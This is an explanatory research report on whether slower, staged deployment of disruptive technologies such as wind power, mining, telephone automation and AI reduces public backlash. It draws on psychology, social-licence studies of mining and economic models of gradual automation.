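# Does slower, staged deployment of disruptive technology reduce public backlash?

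## The claim and how to test it

A disruptive technology displaces existing jobs, industries or habits as it spreads. Railways, nuclear power, genetically modified crops and artificial intelligence (AI) are examples, and all met hostility from some of the people they affected. Regulators, companies and academics often propose releasing such technology slowly and in planned steps, consulting the people it affects, and giving them a share of the gains. The proposal depends on the assumption that hostility is largely a reaction to how a technology is introduced, and that a gentler introduction will provoke less of it. That is hard to test, because a slow release can postpone hostility instead of preventing it.

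In its strongest form, the claim is that slower, staged deployment reduces backlash by reducing injury and surprise, which on this view cause most of the hostility. It holds that faults come to light while few people are exposed to them, displaced workers find other work before the next wave of displacement, and legislators write rules before harm occurs. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a statement about AI generally smarter than people, gives a short version of the argument: a gradual transition lets the public work out what it wants "while the stakes are relatively low".

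### The rival claim

The opposing view is that speed makes a technology acceptable. Few people campaign against something their neighbours already use every day, and a slow rollout gives opponents time to raise money and find allies. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2017) describes how some companies, such as Uber and Airbnb, have built a strategy on speed. They enter a market in a legal grey area, grow "too big to ban" before regulators respond, and then mobilise their customers as a political force. Serafin (2022) notes that Uber eagerly advertised the number of cities it operated in. The strategy often succeeded legally. According to *Uber Über Regulation?*, regulators approved ride-hailing companies in 31 of the 40 largest American cities (77.5 per cent).

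That figure includes no slow entrant for comparison, so it cannot show that speed caused the result. The conditions for success also look narrow. In their summary for Oxford Law Blogs (2017), the two authors say the advantage lies with well-funded, scalable firms whose product appeals to people across the income range. Unlike a wind farm, which has mainly neighbours, such a firm has users it can mobilise.

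Psychology offers a better argument for speed. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, asked when people accept a restriction and when they resist it. In the first of two experiments, 76 students read that lower city speed limits would improve safety. One group also read that the lower limits would definitely come into force, and another read that they would if a majority of officials voted for them, which was likely. A control group read nothing more. Compared with the control group, students who thought the change was certain liked it more, and students who thought it was still open liked it less, though the second difference was marginal (p = 0.06). Frequent drivers accounted for both effects. The second experiment, with 258 Americans and a ban on using a phone while driving, showed the same pattern, and even a "quite small" chance that the ban would fail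 provoked resistance.

Laurin and colleagues group "temporally limited" rules with uncertain ones. If they are right, a step-by-step release or a trial is close to the worst design for avoiding backlash, because it shows people that the matter is still undecided. But their experiments varied only the chance that a rule would be enacted, not how long it would last, so applying their findings to trials is conjecture. They also allow that some changes may be too sudden or abhorrent for anyone to rationalise, which gives some support to staged release.

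Field evidence is consistent with the laboratory evidence. Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, found that San Franciscans warmed to a ban on plastic water bottles, and Ontarians to a smoking ban, once the rule took effect. Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm (2025), in *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation*, argue that this kind of resistance is generally temporary. According to the summary in *Understanding and reducing opposition to system-level policies*, they drew on survey data from 49,674 people and six preregistered experiments with another 4,629. They found that people react worse to a policy before it starts than after, because beforehand they focus on what they personally stand to lose. Faunalytics' *Getting Past The Growing Pains Of Systemic Policy Change* reports that the average opposition rating for workplace smoking bans fell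 between 2005 and 2006 by 17 per cent in Scotland and 6 per cent in Belgium, but not significantly in Spain, where the ban was only partial. The researchers suspect that this prolonged the debate there.

These studies all measure attitudes, not strikes or votes, and they all concern rules that made most people change a habit. A smoker adjusts to standing outside, but it is much less clear that a worker who loses a trade adjusts in the same way. So the rival claim is strongest where each person loses little.

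Advocates of slow and fast deployment agree that a technology is easy to change while it is small and hard to change once industries and habits depend on it. Those who favor slow deployment want the public to use the early period to influence the technology, while those who favor speed want to get through that period before opponents can change it.

### Four levels of backlash, four ways to go slowly

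In this report, backlash means hostile public reaction to a technology, whether in attitudes, votes and laws, organised protest, or violence. These four levels can change separately. Stokes (2015), in *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy*, observes that most people support climate policy, yet the governing party in the Canadian province of Ontario lost between 4 and 10 per cent in elections among voters living near new wind projects. Protests can matter even when they involve fewer people still. Inkstick's *Tilting at Windmills Part I* reports research on opposition to wind power in which the median protest had 23 people in the United States and 34 in Canada. A national poll showing less hostility is therefore poor evidence that a small group of residents won't oppose a project.

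"Slow" has several meanings too. One concerns pace, or how fast a technology spreads through a population or an economy, which can be slow without anyone planning it. AT&T, the dominant American telephone company for most of the twentieth century, set out in the late 1910s to replace its switchboard operators with automatic equipment. It converted its last exchange, on Catalina Island in California, in 1978, according to AT&T's *100 years ago*. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) attribute the delay to how closely call switching was tied to nearly everything else the company did.

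Staged deployment releases a technology in planned steps, by place, user group or capability, with each step depending on the results of the last. Under the European Union's 2001 directive on genetically modified organisms, the scale of release may grow only if evaluation of the earlier steps shows that the next one is safe. A reversible trial is a time-limited deployment that ends unless a further decision renews it. For seven months in 2006, Stockholm charged drivers to enter the city, then stopped the charge and held a referendum. A moratorium halts deployment, by law or agreement, for a set time or until a condition is met. *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety* (Gardels, 2026) shows marchers in London demanding a halt to AI development until Parliament had legislated for safety and democratic control.

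These differ in what happens if nobody makes a new decision. A technology that is spreading slowly keeps spreading. A staged deployment stays at its current stage, a trial ends, and a fixed-term moratorium expires, so deployment begins or resumes. Opponents therefore need a new decision to stop a slow rollout, while supporters need one to continue a trial.

### Five premises

The claim that slow, staged deployment reduces backlash bundles together five premises:

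1. Fast deployment causes hostility that slower deployment would avoid.
2. Somebody uses the time gained to fix faults, retrain people or make rules.
3. The people affected notice this and give credit for it.
4. A developer can hold its pace while rivals press ahead.
5. The lower hostility lasts once deployment reaches full scale.

To test whether speed causes hostility, a study must separate the speed of a change from its size and kind. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) separates speed from size for wages. Its model indicates that automation since 1985 came gradually enough for the labour market to absorb about two-thirds of the resulting shift in demand for workers. If AI reached the same scale by 2030, wages in the most exposed occupations would drop sharply and then recover gradually. Whether lost pay leads to public anger needs separate evidence. Hostility may also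 have causes other than speed. Ontario's government gave towns no right to refuse turbines, and it might have lost just as many votes if the same turbines had been built in the same places over twice as many years.

Slower deployment helps only if someone can use the extra time. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, now favours slowing AI development but thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he recalls asking "what would you do with the extra time?", since the models of the day were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Slow national deployment may also do little for workers if the change is sudden where they live. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2020) found that AT&T's automation of telephone operation was gradual across the country but abrupt in each place. Smaller cities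 typically switched all at once, and the number of women aged 16 to 25 working there as operators fell immediately by 50 to 80 per cent. Later cohorts found other work, such as typing or restaurant jobs. Women who were already operators were less likely to be working a decade later, and those who did work were more likely to have moved to lower-paid occupations.

The premise that advocates mention least is that the public will give developers credit for going slowly. This credit is not always necessary, because a worker who never loses her job has no grievance, whether or not she knows why she kept it. When slower deployment still causes some harm, though, goodwill depends on people believing that the effort is sincere, and announcing caution can backfire. Gardels argues that conceding the danger of AI raises public anxiety. The developer's motive matters too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should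 Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for everyone to slow down.

AT&T could take six decades partly because it had so few rivals; by the early 1930s it served 79 per cent of American telephones. AI developers face more competition. Anthropic committed on its own to one of the three steps in Amodei's plan, giving outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Limits on the rate of progress need agreement across the industry, and then between governments. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* also looks to coordinated action when development needs slowing, and ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported a split over the idea. Amodei's sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), argues that a leading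 firm can draw competitors towards better practice by example, as when recruits tell the companies they turned down why they chose a more responsible one. He still wants legal speed limits. Example may well spread a safety practice, but it is less likely to persuade a competitor to give up its lead.

### Delay or reduction

The remaining question is whether lower hostility lasts. A measure can postpone hostility (delay), or it can lower the peak and the total over time (reduction). To show the difference, the invented figures below give the percentage of a population opposed to a technology in each of eight years. The technology arrives everywhere in year one under fast release and reaches full scale in year three under both slow releases.

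| Path | Y1 | Y2 | Y3 | Y4 | Y5 | Y6 | Y7 | Y8 | Peak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast release | 60 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 260 |
| Slow release, mere delay | 10 | 10 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 240 |
| Slow release, real reduction | 10 | 10 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 160 |

In year two, both slow paths stand at 10 per cent and fast release at 60. A researcher who stops there will report a fifty-point success for both and be wrong about mere delay. Stopping in year four can be worse. Fast release is then at 20 per cent, mere delay at 60 and real reduction at 30, so a single survey makes even the policy that worked look like a failure. From year six on, all three paths are at 20 per cent and a survey cannot tell them apart.

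Comparing the peaks gives the right answer: 60 per cent under fast release, 60 under mere delay and 30 under real reduction. Comparing the totals can mislead, because mere delay looks slightly better than fast release, at 240 against 260. This happens only because mere delay replaces two years at the long-run level of 20 per cent with two quiet years at 10 per cent, before the technology has fully arrived. Counting from the year of full release removes this difference. The first six years then total 220 under fast release, 220 under mere delay and 140 under real reduction.

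Someone who holds the rival claim would expect opposition to rise during the wait, not stay low, because opponents are using the time to organise. If the opponents win a ban in year two, the technology never reaches full scale and there is no later peak in opposition to measure.

### Which studies can tell

Comparing countries that moved slowly with countries that moved fast is misleading, mainly because of reverse causation. A rollout may be slow because people already opposed it. If protests hold up licences in one country and nobody protests in another, the slow country will show more hostility, and slowness will look harmful even though the hostility came first. The error can also run in the opposite direction, when a government with a trusting public has time for pilots and consultation and then wrongly credits them for goodwill that already existed. Research on AI has a similar problem.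 *What is Work For?* (2026), a survey study of jobs and politics, cautions that politically alienated people may perceive a greater threat from AI, in which case the perceived threat did not cause their alienation.

Comparing slow technologies with fast ones also largely means comparing frightening technologies with convenient ones, since reactors take years to license and apps take seconds to install. One reactor accident can turn opinion in every country, however quickly each one built, so the shift in opinion is not evidence about pace. But a country that built quickly has more reactors that can fail, so an accident there is partly an effect of its pace.

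The best designs for testing whether staged deployment reduces backlash or only delays it are, in rough order, staggered rollouts, before-and-after surveys with a control group, and randomised survey experiments. Uncontrolled before-and-after surveys and comparisons between countries are the weakest.

Of these methods, randomised survey experiments are the best at isolating a cause. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents saw two imaginary proposals for regulating AI side by side, chose one and rated both. The proposals could differ in purpose (safety or innovation), in who drew them up (government or technology firms) and in whether they applied nationally or internationally. Because chance decided which features each person saw, differences in the answers come from those features. A researcher could compare sudden and staged rollouts in the same way. Survey experiments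 rank third here because they take only minutes and respondents have nothing at stake. They record only a first reaction, so they can't show whether staging reduces backlash or just delays it.

Surveys taken before and after a real event avoid that weakness. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares 1,514 Swiss residents surveyed in early 2022, before ChatGPT's launch, with 1,488 surveyed in mid-2023, after it. Acceptance of AI fell in four of seven decision-making scenarios. But ChatGPT reached all of Switzerland at once, so the drop also reflects anything else that changed Swiss opinion in those eighteen months. A control group of similar people whom the technology had not yet reached would let researchers separate ChatGPT's effect from those other influences, but such a group is hard to find when software is released worldwide.

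A staggered rollout provides a comparison group. Of the 2,846 smaller American cities that Feigenbaum and Gross studied, 261 had switched to dial telephones by 1940, and the rest served as the comparison. AT&T switched cities because connecting calls by hand was growing more complex, not because of local labour conditions, and similar-sized cities with and without the change had followed similar trends for decades beforehand. However, Feigenbaum and Gross measured employment, not hostility. The nearest equivalent for hostility is Stokes's study of Ontario, where turbine sites were chosen partly for wind speed and towns could not refuse them, so prior opposition had little chance to influence the rollout. *Causal Inference in Longitudinal Data under Unknown Interference* (2021) describes the data, which cover 6,186 precincts over three elections, with turbine proposals in 53 of them by 2007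 and 131 by 2011. In precincts with a proposal, the governing Liberals lost 3.9 to 5.0 points and turnout rose by 2.4.

Even so, the Ontario evidence shows that turbines lost the government votes, but not whether building them more slowly would have reduced the loss. Testing that would require the pace of deployment to vary from place to place for reasons unrelated to public opinion, and surveys that continue well past full deployment. Spillovers also make the effect harder to measure. Stokes found that voters up to three kilometres from a project also punished the government, and the 2021 re-analysis, which measured effects up to five kilometres away, produced larger estimates than the original. If people react to nearby projects, the comparison group is affected too, and the study will understate the effect.

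## Social licence: trust and fair treatment

The Ontario study does not establish whether voters resented the wind turbines themselves or having no say over them. Researchers studying mining have tried to separate those two grievances using the idea of a social licence, which is the continuing acceptance of a company's activity by the people it affects, as distinct from legal permission. Their main finding is that people accept a mine more readily when they trust the company, and trust it more when they think it has treated them fairly. If the same is true of other technologies, going slowly would reduce hostility mainly where developers use the time to treat people better.

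### Where the term came from

Vanclay (2026) shows in *Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’* that the phrase was in use before March 1997, when most histories say Jim Cooney, an executive at the mining company Placer Dome, coined it. A Shell executive warned in June 1996 that an oil company could lose its social licence, and the head of National Australia Bank used the phrase that August. Neither seems to have thought it needed explaining. The shorter "licence to operate" appears 14 times in the 1995 report of a British inquiry into the future of companies. The inquiry's director told Vanclay that he had heard it from Robert Malpas, a former managing director of BP, who said it was already common in the extractive industries. So the idea probably came from mining and oil, but nobody knows who coined the term.

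In an early use of "social licence", Jerry Ellis, deputy chairman of the Australian mining company BHP, said in December 1996 that a company needed broad community consent, and that BHP had mishandled this on the Ok Tedi river system in Papua New Guinea. He said BHP had talked to the people living where the sediment was worst but had not listened to them carefully enough. BHP had settled with the landholders out of court that June, after long litigation.

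### How researchers measure it

The best-known model of social licence, by Ian Thomson and Robert Boutilier, is a pyramid with four levels, described in *The Social Licence to Operate and Coal Seam Gas Development* (Williams and Walton, 2013). At the bottom, people withhold the licence. They accept a project once they think it legitimate, meaning that they see some chance of benefiting and of having their concerns addressed. They approve of it once the company becomes credible by listening, keeping promises and dealing fairly. At the top, they identify with the project and see their own future as tied to it, which takes a high level of trust. A later version replaces the boundaries between levels with four perceptions that surveys can measure: whether the project benefits the respondent, whether it is good for the region, whether the company listens and keeps its word, and whether the company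 and local institutions have a lasting regard for each other's interests.

Surveys usually measure social licence as a score. In *Stakeholder engagement processes for mining projects*, a study by Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, McCrea, Walton and Measham (2018) asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that they would tolerate, accept, approve and embrace a mine. Vanclay objects to measuring social licence at all. He regards it as a metaphor for a relationship that keeps changing, so a score from one date is a poor guide to the next. His objection is fair for a single survey but weaker for a series of them.

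### Trust as the link

In *The paths to social licence to operate*, Moffat and Zhang (2014) studied how people's dealings with a mining company lead them to accept or reject its mine. Their study was longitudinal, with data collected at more than one time in an Australian mining region. They measured three possible influences: the quality of people's contact with company staff, whether people thought the staff had treated them fairly (procedural fairness), and how far the mine had harmed local services and facilities. They also measured trust in the company and acceptance of the mine.

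They used path analysis to connect these. The researcher draws a diagram with arrows from supposed causes to their effects, then uses linked regressions to estimate the strength of each arrow while holding the others constant. The strength of an indirect route is the product of the strengths of its arrows. If contact raises trust by 0.32 of a standard deviation, and trust raises acceptance by 0.56, then contact raises acceptance by about 0.18 by way of trust. Because the researcher chose the direction of each arrow, the data can show that an arrow is weak but not that it points the right way.

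Residents who had better contact with the company, or who felt fairly treated, trusted it more and so accepted the mine more. Harm to local services lowered trust and, through it, acceptance. An earlier study of gas development in Queensland's Surat Basin, summarised by Williams and Walton, found that trust was the only consistent predictor of acceptance.

Kleene (2020), in *On granting a social license to operate*, a master's thesis, tried the same model on a survey of 403 people living near a mine in southern Portugal, and the worked example above uses its figures. Good contact had an indirect effect on acceptance of 0.18, and procedural fairness one of 0.21. The amount of contact had no significant effect, nor did the mine's negative impacts. (The thesis also gives 0.62 for the effect of fairness on trust, which is too high to fit an indirect effect of 0.21 and may be a misprint.)

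These coefficients need cautious interpretation because average approval of the Portuguese mine was 8.2 out of 10, so the analysis mostly explains differences among neighbours who already approved of it. About half the respondents had never heard from the company, and Kleene writes that they could not be included, which leaves perhaps 200 people. The survey also took place only once, so the thesis repeats the Australian model without its main strength, repeated surveys.

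### Three countries

Most of the people whose votes and taxes affect mining do not live near a mine. In *Understanding the social licence to operate of mining at the national scale*, Zhang, Moffat and colleagues surveyed 5,121 people in Australia, 5,122 in China and 1,598 in Chile. They asked about procedural fairness, distributional fairness (whether people think costs and gains are divided fairly) and confidence in the rules and authorities that govern the industry. Each affected acceptance of mining both directly and through trust. Respondents in all three countries rated their experience of these rather low.

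The importance of each factor differed between countries. In a separate CSIRO study, *Chinese attitudes towards mining*, financial benefits to the respondent, their family and the average Chinese person were the strongest positive predictor of acceptance, and environmental damage was among the strongest negative ones. CSIRO's *Building trust is key to minings social licence* found that Australians broadly accepted mining, but that their support was fragile and depended on impacts, governance and how the industry shared its benefits. A developer that copies a consultation scheme from one country to another may therefore address the wrong grievance.

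### What happened when CSIRO randomised the letter

Surveys like these cannot show that fair treatment causes acceptance, since someone who already likes the mine may remember its staff more kindly. McCrea and colleagues avoided this problem with an experiment for the Australian government. They asked residents of five mining states, all living outside the capital cities, to imagine that an invented firm, Nortor Mining Corporation, wanted to open a mine near their town. Each participant read one of four letters from the company. The reported sample is 1,221, but the four groups add up to 1,121.

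Each participant read one of four randomly assigned letters. The basic letter described the project and invited the reader to an information session. The second added the project's benefits, which independent research put at 200 to 400 lasting local jobs. The third instead added information on governance and engagement. In it, the company promised a nine-member working committee with a majority of local residents, explained the state's environmental rules and the heavy penalties for breaking them, and told readers how to comment on its plans. The fourth letter included both the benefits and the information on governance and engagement.

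| Average score, 1 to 7 | Without and with benefit information | Without and with governance and engagement information |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of the mine | 4.2 to 4.3 | 4.2 to 4.4 (significant) |
| Intention to oppose it | 3.5 to 3.6 | 3.7 to 3.5 (significant) |
| Trust in the company | 4.1 to 4.2 | 4.0 to 4.3 (significant) |
| Quality of the relationship | 4.4 to 4.6 (significant) | 4.4 to 4.6 (significant) |
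| Distributional fairness | 4.3 to 4.5 (significant) | 4.4 to 4.5 |

Information about governance and engagement raised acceptance, but only by 0.2 on a seven-point scale. Information about benefits did not change it, and combining the two added nothing further. The type of project and its location mattered more than the content of the company's letter. Acceptance averaged 3.98 for a coal seam gas project and 4.49 for an iron ore mine, a gap more than twice the effect of the information. The gap between New South Wales (4.01) and Western Australia (4.63) was three times that effect.

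The result for benefits can be reconciled with the same team's path analysis, in which perceived benefits were the most important influence on acceptance. The news of 200 to 400 jobs raised perceived benefits only from 5.0 to 5.2, and a larger increase might have had a stronger effect. The governance letter was also longer and more detailed, and it combined a promise from the company with a description of state regulation. In an earlier round that added these elements one at a time, city residents gave the best scores to letters that included the government's requirements. People may have responded at least as much to the prospect of a regulator with powers as to the offer of a committee.

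### The hearing that counts and the hearing that doesn't

The promise of a committee draws on the voice effect, a well-established finding in psychology. People judge a decision to be fairer, and accept it more readily even when it goes against them, if they could speak before it was made. Kleene cites 1988 work by Robert Bies and Debra Shapiro, in which people were more willing to accept bad consequences if they had a voice in the decision or understood the reasons for it.

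People may value a hearing because they expect it to change the result or because being heard is a sign of respect, and these reasons lead to different advice. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested the two explanations in 1990 by letting some students comment on a work target before the experimenter set it, and others only afterwards, when comments could change nothing. Both groups thought the process was fairer than did students who had no say, and those who spoke beforehand thought it fairest. So both respect and the hope of influence contribute to the effect.

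A company that holds hearings it intends to ignore may make residents more resentful. Laboratory work by Robert Folger and others in the late 1970s identified a frustration effect: people who get a say and then find that it made no difference can resent a bad outcome more than people who never had a say. Residents who spend two years at public meetings about a mine, and then watch it open unchanged, lose a good deal more than the students in the 1990 experiment did.

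In *The effect of community consultation on perceptions of a proposed mine*, Walsh, van der Plank and Behrens studied plans for an open-cut mineral sands mine on farmland in Victoria, Australia. The company held public meetings, met affected landowners, opened an office in the local town and satisfied the state's consultation requirements. Yet being consulted turned residents against the mine, partly because of how the company ran the process and partly because of the people it sent. Residents, officials and the company also disagreed about what consultation was for. The researchers add that people who feel shut out can seem apathetic, so a company may mistake low attendance for contentment.

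The evidence is thin. Only 32 of the 97 households that received a questionnaire replied, and the researchers interviewed 20 people. There was no similar town without consultation to compare with, so residents might have been angrier if the company had told them nothing. The case does show that a firm can lose people's goodwill through a hearing that meets every formal requirement.

The Nortor experiment could not detect any of this, because respondents never learned whether the committee met or whether the company took its advice. Keeping such a promise may lower hostility permanently, but breaking it may cause opposition to fall at first and then rise by more than it fell, which would be worse than only delaying it.

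### Criticisms and replies

Unlike an ordinary licence, a social licence has no issuer, written terms or procedure for withdrawing it. Stuart, Bond and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptualising social licence to operate*, note that researchers have not agreed what it is, whose acceptance counts or how much agreement it takes. Williams and Walton point out that in Queensland, a farmer with gas wells on his land and a shopkeeper in the nearest town want different things from the same industry, although the word "licence" suggests a single permit from a single community. The usual reply is that the word is only a figure of speech, and that acceptance comes in degrees and from many groups.

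Social licence is a figure of speech, but it can affect policy. In October 2017 the Scottish Government cited a lack of social licence when it announced an effective ban on fracking, despite expert evidence that regulators could make the practice safe. The ban followed a long moratorium and a public consultation, so a slow, consultative process still ended in refusal. Social licence has no agreed test, so companies can easily claim to have it and governments can easily deny that they do.

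Critics also suspect that companies use social licence to manage their reputations. John Owen and Deanna Kemp argued in 2013 that the idea grew out of risk management and treats residents as a hazard to control. Walsh and colleagues summarise their view as being that the industry cares more about reducing direct opposition than about engaging with communities throughout a project's life. Parsons, Lacey and Moffat (2014), in *Maintaining legitimacy of a contested practice*, found pressures within the minerals industry to keep social licence a local matter, limit regulation and marginalise dissent. Moffat also co-wrote the path model, so this criticism does not come only from outsiders.

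Vanclay accepts that companies sometimes misuse the term "social licence", but thinks it still pushes them to consider local views. He insists that communities grant the licence and companies cannot simply claim to have it. His defence holds where residents have some power to refuse but is weak elsewhere. Much of the research comes from CSIRO, which founded a research alliance with the gas company Australia Pacific LNG in 2011. The alliance published Williams and Walton's review. This link to industry doesn't make the findings wrong, but it may help explain why researchers so often study how a company can win acceptance and so seldom study whether residents have good reason to refuse it.

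A project can also go ahead without public acceptance, or fail despite it. Stuart and colleagues note that people may reject a mine but keep quiet, or object loudly but lack the power to stop it, and that a mine most people accept may close for unrelated reasons. Some countries give municipalities a veto over nuclear waste sites, which gives local opinion legal force. Without a veto, an operating mine is poor evidence that its neighbours consent to it. Vanclay similarly argues that protest shows a social licence is missing, but that a lack of protest does not prove one exists. Polls therefore detect hostility that strikes and blockades do not, and a company that watches only for blockades will notice the problem late.

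The most serious weakness is that most of the studies are correlational. In the Nortor experiment, 46 per cent of respondents thought the environment was fragile and that society needed large changes. Whichever letter they read, they rated the company lower than other respondents did on trust, fairness, benefits and acceptance. A general outlook that affects every answer will produce strong links in a path model even if fairness has no effect on acceptance. Some of the questions also nearly repeat each other, since one asks whether the company would do the right thing and another whether it is open and honest. Moffat and Zhang's repeated measurements help show the order of events, but they do not rule out the effect of a constant outlook.

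Randomisation does rule it out, and the effect survived, though it was modest. The letters shifted trust by 0.3 points and acceptance by 0.2. These figures are a better guide than the 71 per cent of variation in acceptance explained by the path analysis in McCrea and colleagues to what a developer can achieve with an early promise of fair treatment, although years of good conduct might achieve more.

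### What this implies about pace

None of these studies compares a fast project with a slow one, so any conclusion about pace is an inference. The most direct link between pace and trust is harm to local services. A mine that brings in its whole workforce at once can fill the rental housing and the doctors' surgeries before anyone has built more. Phasing the work would leave time to build, which should protect trust, judging by Moffat and Zhang's results. The Portuguese survey is evidence against this, since negative impacts had no significant effect there, but few people in that sample had experienced much harm.

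Trust also takes time to build. Williams and Walton report that companies often underestimate how long it takes to form a relationship with a community, and overestimate how good the relationship is. A slower schedule gives them that time. But in Portugal the quality of contact mattered, not the quantity, so a company that spends the extra years sending out newsletters probably gains little. Research on renewable energy reviewed by Walsh and colleagues generally favours starting to talk as soon as possible, and a firm can do that and still build quickly.

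Each new stage of a deployment requires a decision, which gives residents another chance to be heard. If their complaints about the first stage visibly change the second, they have evidence that speaking up works, and the voice effect should favour the developer. If the stages follow a fixed timetable whatever residents say, each one gives them a fresh reason to feel ignored. The same schedule could therefore lower or raise hostility, depending on whether the developer can change course.

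The governance letter, which invited residents to shape the mine, reduced opposition. This seems to conflict with Laurin's experiments, in which people resisted a rule more when its adoption was still uncertain. But in all four letters the company had not yet obtained its mining lease, so the matter was undecided for every reader, and the letters differed only in how much say readers would have. A staged rollout involves both uncertainty, which may provoke resistance, and a real hearing, which may soften it.

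Showing whether any softening lasts would take repeated surveys of the same place over several years, which are rare. In one such series, an alliance between CSIRO and the gas industry surveyed the Western Downs, a gas-producing region of Queensland, in 2014, 2016 and 2018 (GISERA, 2019). Overall community wellbeing hardly changed, although five of its fifteen dimensions did. The wellbeing questions deliberately left out gas, so the results show that community wellbeing was stable but not whether residents had come to accept the industry. A direct test would add a fifth version of the Nortor letter, promising a staged opening. Researchers would then have to return to residents of a real project after the company had kept or broken that promise.

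## Why slower adoption might hurt fewer workers

The mining studies concern how a developer treats the people living around a project. A technology that replaces workers also takes away their income, which a fair hearing does not restore. Several economists argue that slower adoption would lower displaced workers' adjustment cost, which is what they lose while they move to other work. Their research is the main economic support for the premise that fast deployment causes hostility that slower deployment would avoid.

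Slower adoption might hurt fewer workers because changing occupation is hard. A clerk whose work a machine can now do has to find a job elsewhere, may need to retrain, and often starts again on lower pay because her skills do not transfer. Her income drops early and recovers only over years. Lenders seldom let her borrow against her later wages to soften the drop, and few households have much in savings. The median American household had $1,714 in liquid wealth in 2010, according to a figure cited in *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024). Some workers give up and never return to work. The firm that buys the machine bears none of these losses, so it automates as fast as its own profits justify. With slower adoption, more clerks would change occupation or retire before wages in their trade fell, so fewer would lose income.

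### How slowly workers leave

Lehr and Restrepo model this with an economy made up of "islands", each a kind of job. A new technology can do the work of some islands, and it gets cheaper every year. Workers on those islands compete with the technology, so their wage falls to whatever it costs. Workers on other islands gain because the whole economy produces more. Each year a constant fraction of the people on the disrupted islands manage to leave.

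To estimate that fraction, they use the automation of routine jobs in the United States, meaning the clerical, sales, production and transport jobs that made up 37.5 per cent of employment in 1985. Using Guido Matias Cortes's data, they find that wages in these occupations fell by 22 to 30 per cent relative to others. People who held such jobs in 1985 had 16 per cent slower income growth by 2007 than comparable workers. These workers bore about 70 per cent of the wage decline in their old occupations, though they would have escaped most of it if moving had been easy. The model reproduces that share if 2.7 per cent of them leave each year.

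The proportion of workers still in disrupted jobs after t years is then e^(−0.027t), or 76 per cent after ten years and 51 per cent after 25. Lehr and Restrepo allow for a further 2 per cent a year as older workers retire and their successors start in undisrupted jobs, which lowers the proportions to 63 and 31 per cent.

Their government counts everyone's welfare equally and can tax the use of the new technology. The best tax adds up a contribution from each group of workers, and each contribution is the product of three numbers:

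- the group's wage bill divided by spending on the technology
- how much more an extra dollar is worth to the group than to the average person
- the percentage fall in the group's wage when use of the technology rises by 1 per cent

Suppose, hypothetically, that a group's wage bill is twice the spending on the technology, an extra dollar is worth 20 per cent more to its members than to the average person, and their wage falls by 0.2 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in use of the technology. The group adds 2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 8 percentage points, to the tax. Once half its members have found other work, it adds only 4. The tax is temporary because it helps only people still in the old jobs.

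Lehr and Restrepo estimate that the best tax on automating routine jobs was 7.5 to 10 per cent between 1985 and 1995, falling to 1 per cent by 2020 in the scenario where it declines fastest. (Their detailed results give a wider range for the initial tax, 7 to 16 per cent, depending on whether households can borrow and share risks.) Without a tax, they estimate, automation left disrupted workers worse off by the equivalent of 1 to 3 per cent of their consumption and everyone else better off by 8 per cent. The tax would have made disrupted workers better off by 2 to 4 points, enough to turn their average loss into a gain, and reduced everyone else's gain by 1 to 2 points.

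If workers can save, the best tax on automation is so high at first that nobody automates for about five years. Lehr and Restrepo point out that this amounts to announcing the technology and committing to deploy it gradually about six years later. Workers use the warning to save and look for other jobs. On this account, much of the benefit comes from advance notice, so a developer that publishes a timetable is better for workers than one that is merely slow.

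### Taxing adoption and slowing invention

Lehr and Restrepo argue for taxing the use of new technology, not for slowing its advance. Suppose a machine does for $80 a task that a worker used to do for $100, so workers who stay must accept $80. A 10 per cent tax on using the machine raises its cost to $88, which lets those workers earn $88. The government collects the extra $8 and returns it to households. Society loses only where the tax stops firms from using the machine, and a small tax stops only the uses that were barely worth $80.

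Suppose instead that engineers make slower progress and the machine costs $88 to run. The wage is again $88, so workers are just as well protected. But the extra $8 is now a real cost on every task the machine does, and nobody receives it. A small tax therefore protects workers with almost no loss of welfare, while slower invention causes a substantial loss. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that welfare would have been 0.42 per cent lower if automation technology had advanced half as fast, even with no tax in place. With the best tax in place, faster invention always helps in their model, because the government can hold back adoption whenever it needs to.

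Halting the development of new AI models resembles slowing invention, while delaying the release of a finished model slows only adoption. The argument that slowing down protects workers is much stronger for a delay than for a halt.

How much is lost by slowing invention depends on how much automation adds to output, and Restrepo's own work with Daron Acemoglu suggests that it has added less than one might think. Firms have a reason to automate jobs that pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere, even when the machine is hardly more productive. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2024) estimates that automating such jobs offset 60 to 90 per cent of the productivity gains from automation in the United States since 1980. If so, slower invention would probably have sacrificed less than the 0.42 per cent figure implies.

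### Colombia's tariffs

Removing a tariff exposes workers to competition much as a new machine does, and a government can choose the pace. Colombia cut its average tariff on manufactured imports from 40 per cent in 1990 to about 13 per cent by 1992. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that about 3 per cent of workers in the industries that lost protection could leave each year. In their model, the best policy begins with a large immediate cut but keeps about a quarter of the initial protection after ten years. Colombia's pace would have been right only if 20 per cent of workers could leave each year, so that 14 per cent remained after a decade.

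Even so, a gradual reform would have reduced these workers' losses only slightly. Under the actual reform, the disrupted 3.4 per cent of the workforce lost the equivalent of 10 to 12 per cent of their consumption. A gradual version would have reduced that loss by 1 to 2 percentage points, while everyone else would have lost 0.1 to 0.2 points.

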